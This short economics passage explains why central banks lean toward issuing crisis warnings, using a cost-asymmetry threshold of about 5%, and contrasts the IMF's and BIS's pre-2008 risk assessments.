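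Central bankers have reasons to lean toward issuing warnings, even though they have no financial stake in the boom. The public blames them for a crisis they failed to mention and soon forgets a warning that came to nothing. If missing a crisis is 20 times as embarrassing for a central bank as raising a false alarm, it should issue a warning whenever it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. An official warning is therefore compatible with quite a low probability of a crisis. Central banks also have some reason to hold back, because one that sounds truly frightened could start the run it fears.

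Official judgements of financial risk had a mixed record before the 2008 crisis. In April 2006 the IMF wrote that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk to a wider range of investors. The BIS was much more worried in those years about easy credit and rising debt, and it turned out to be closer to the truth.
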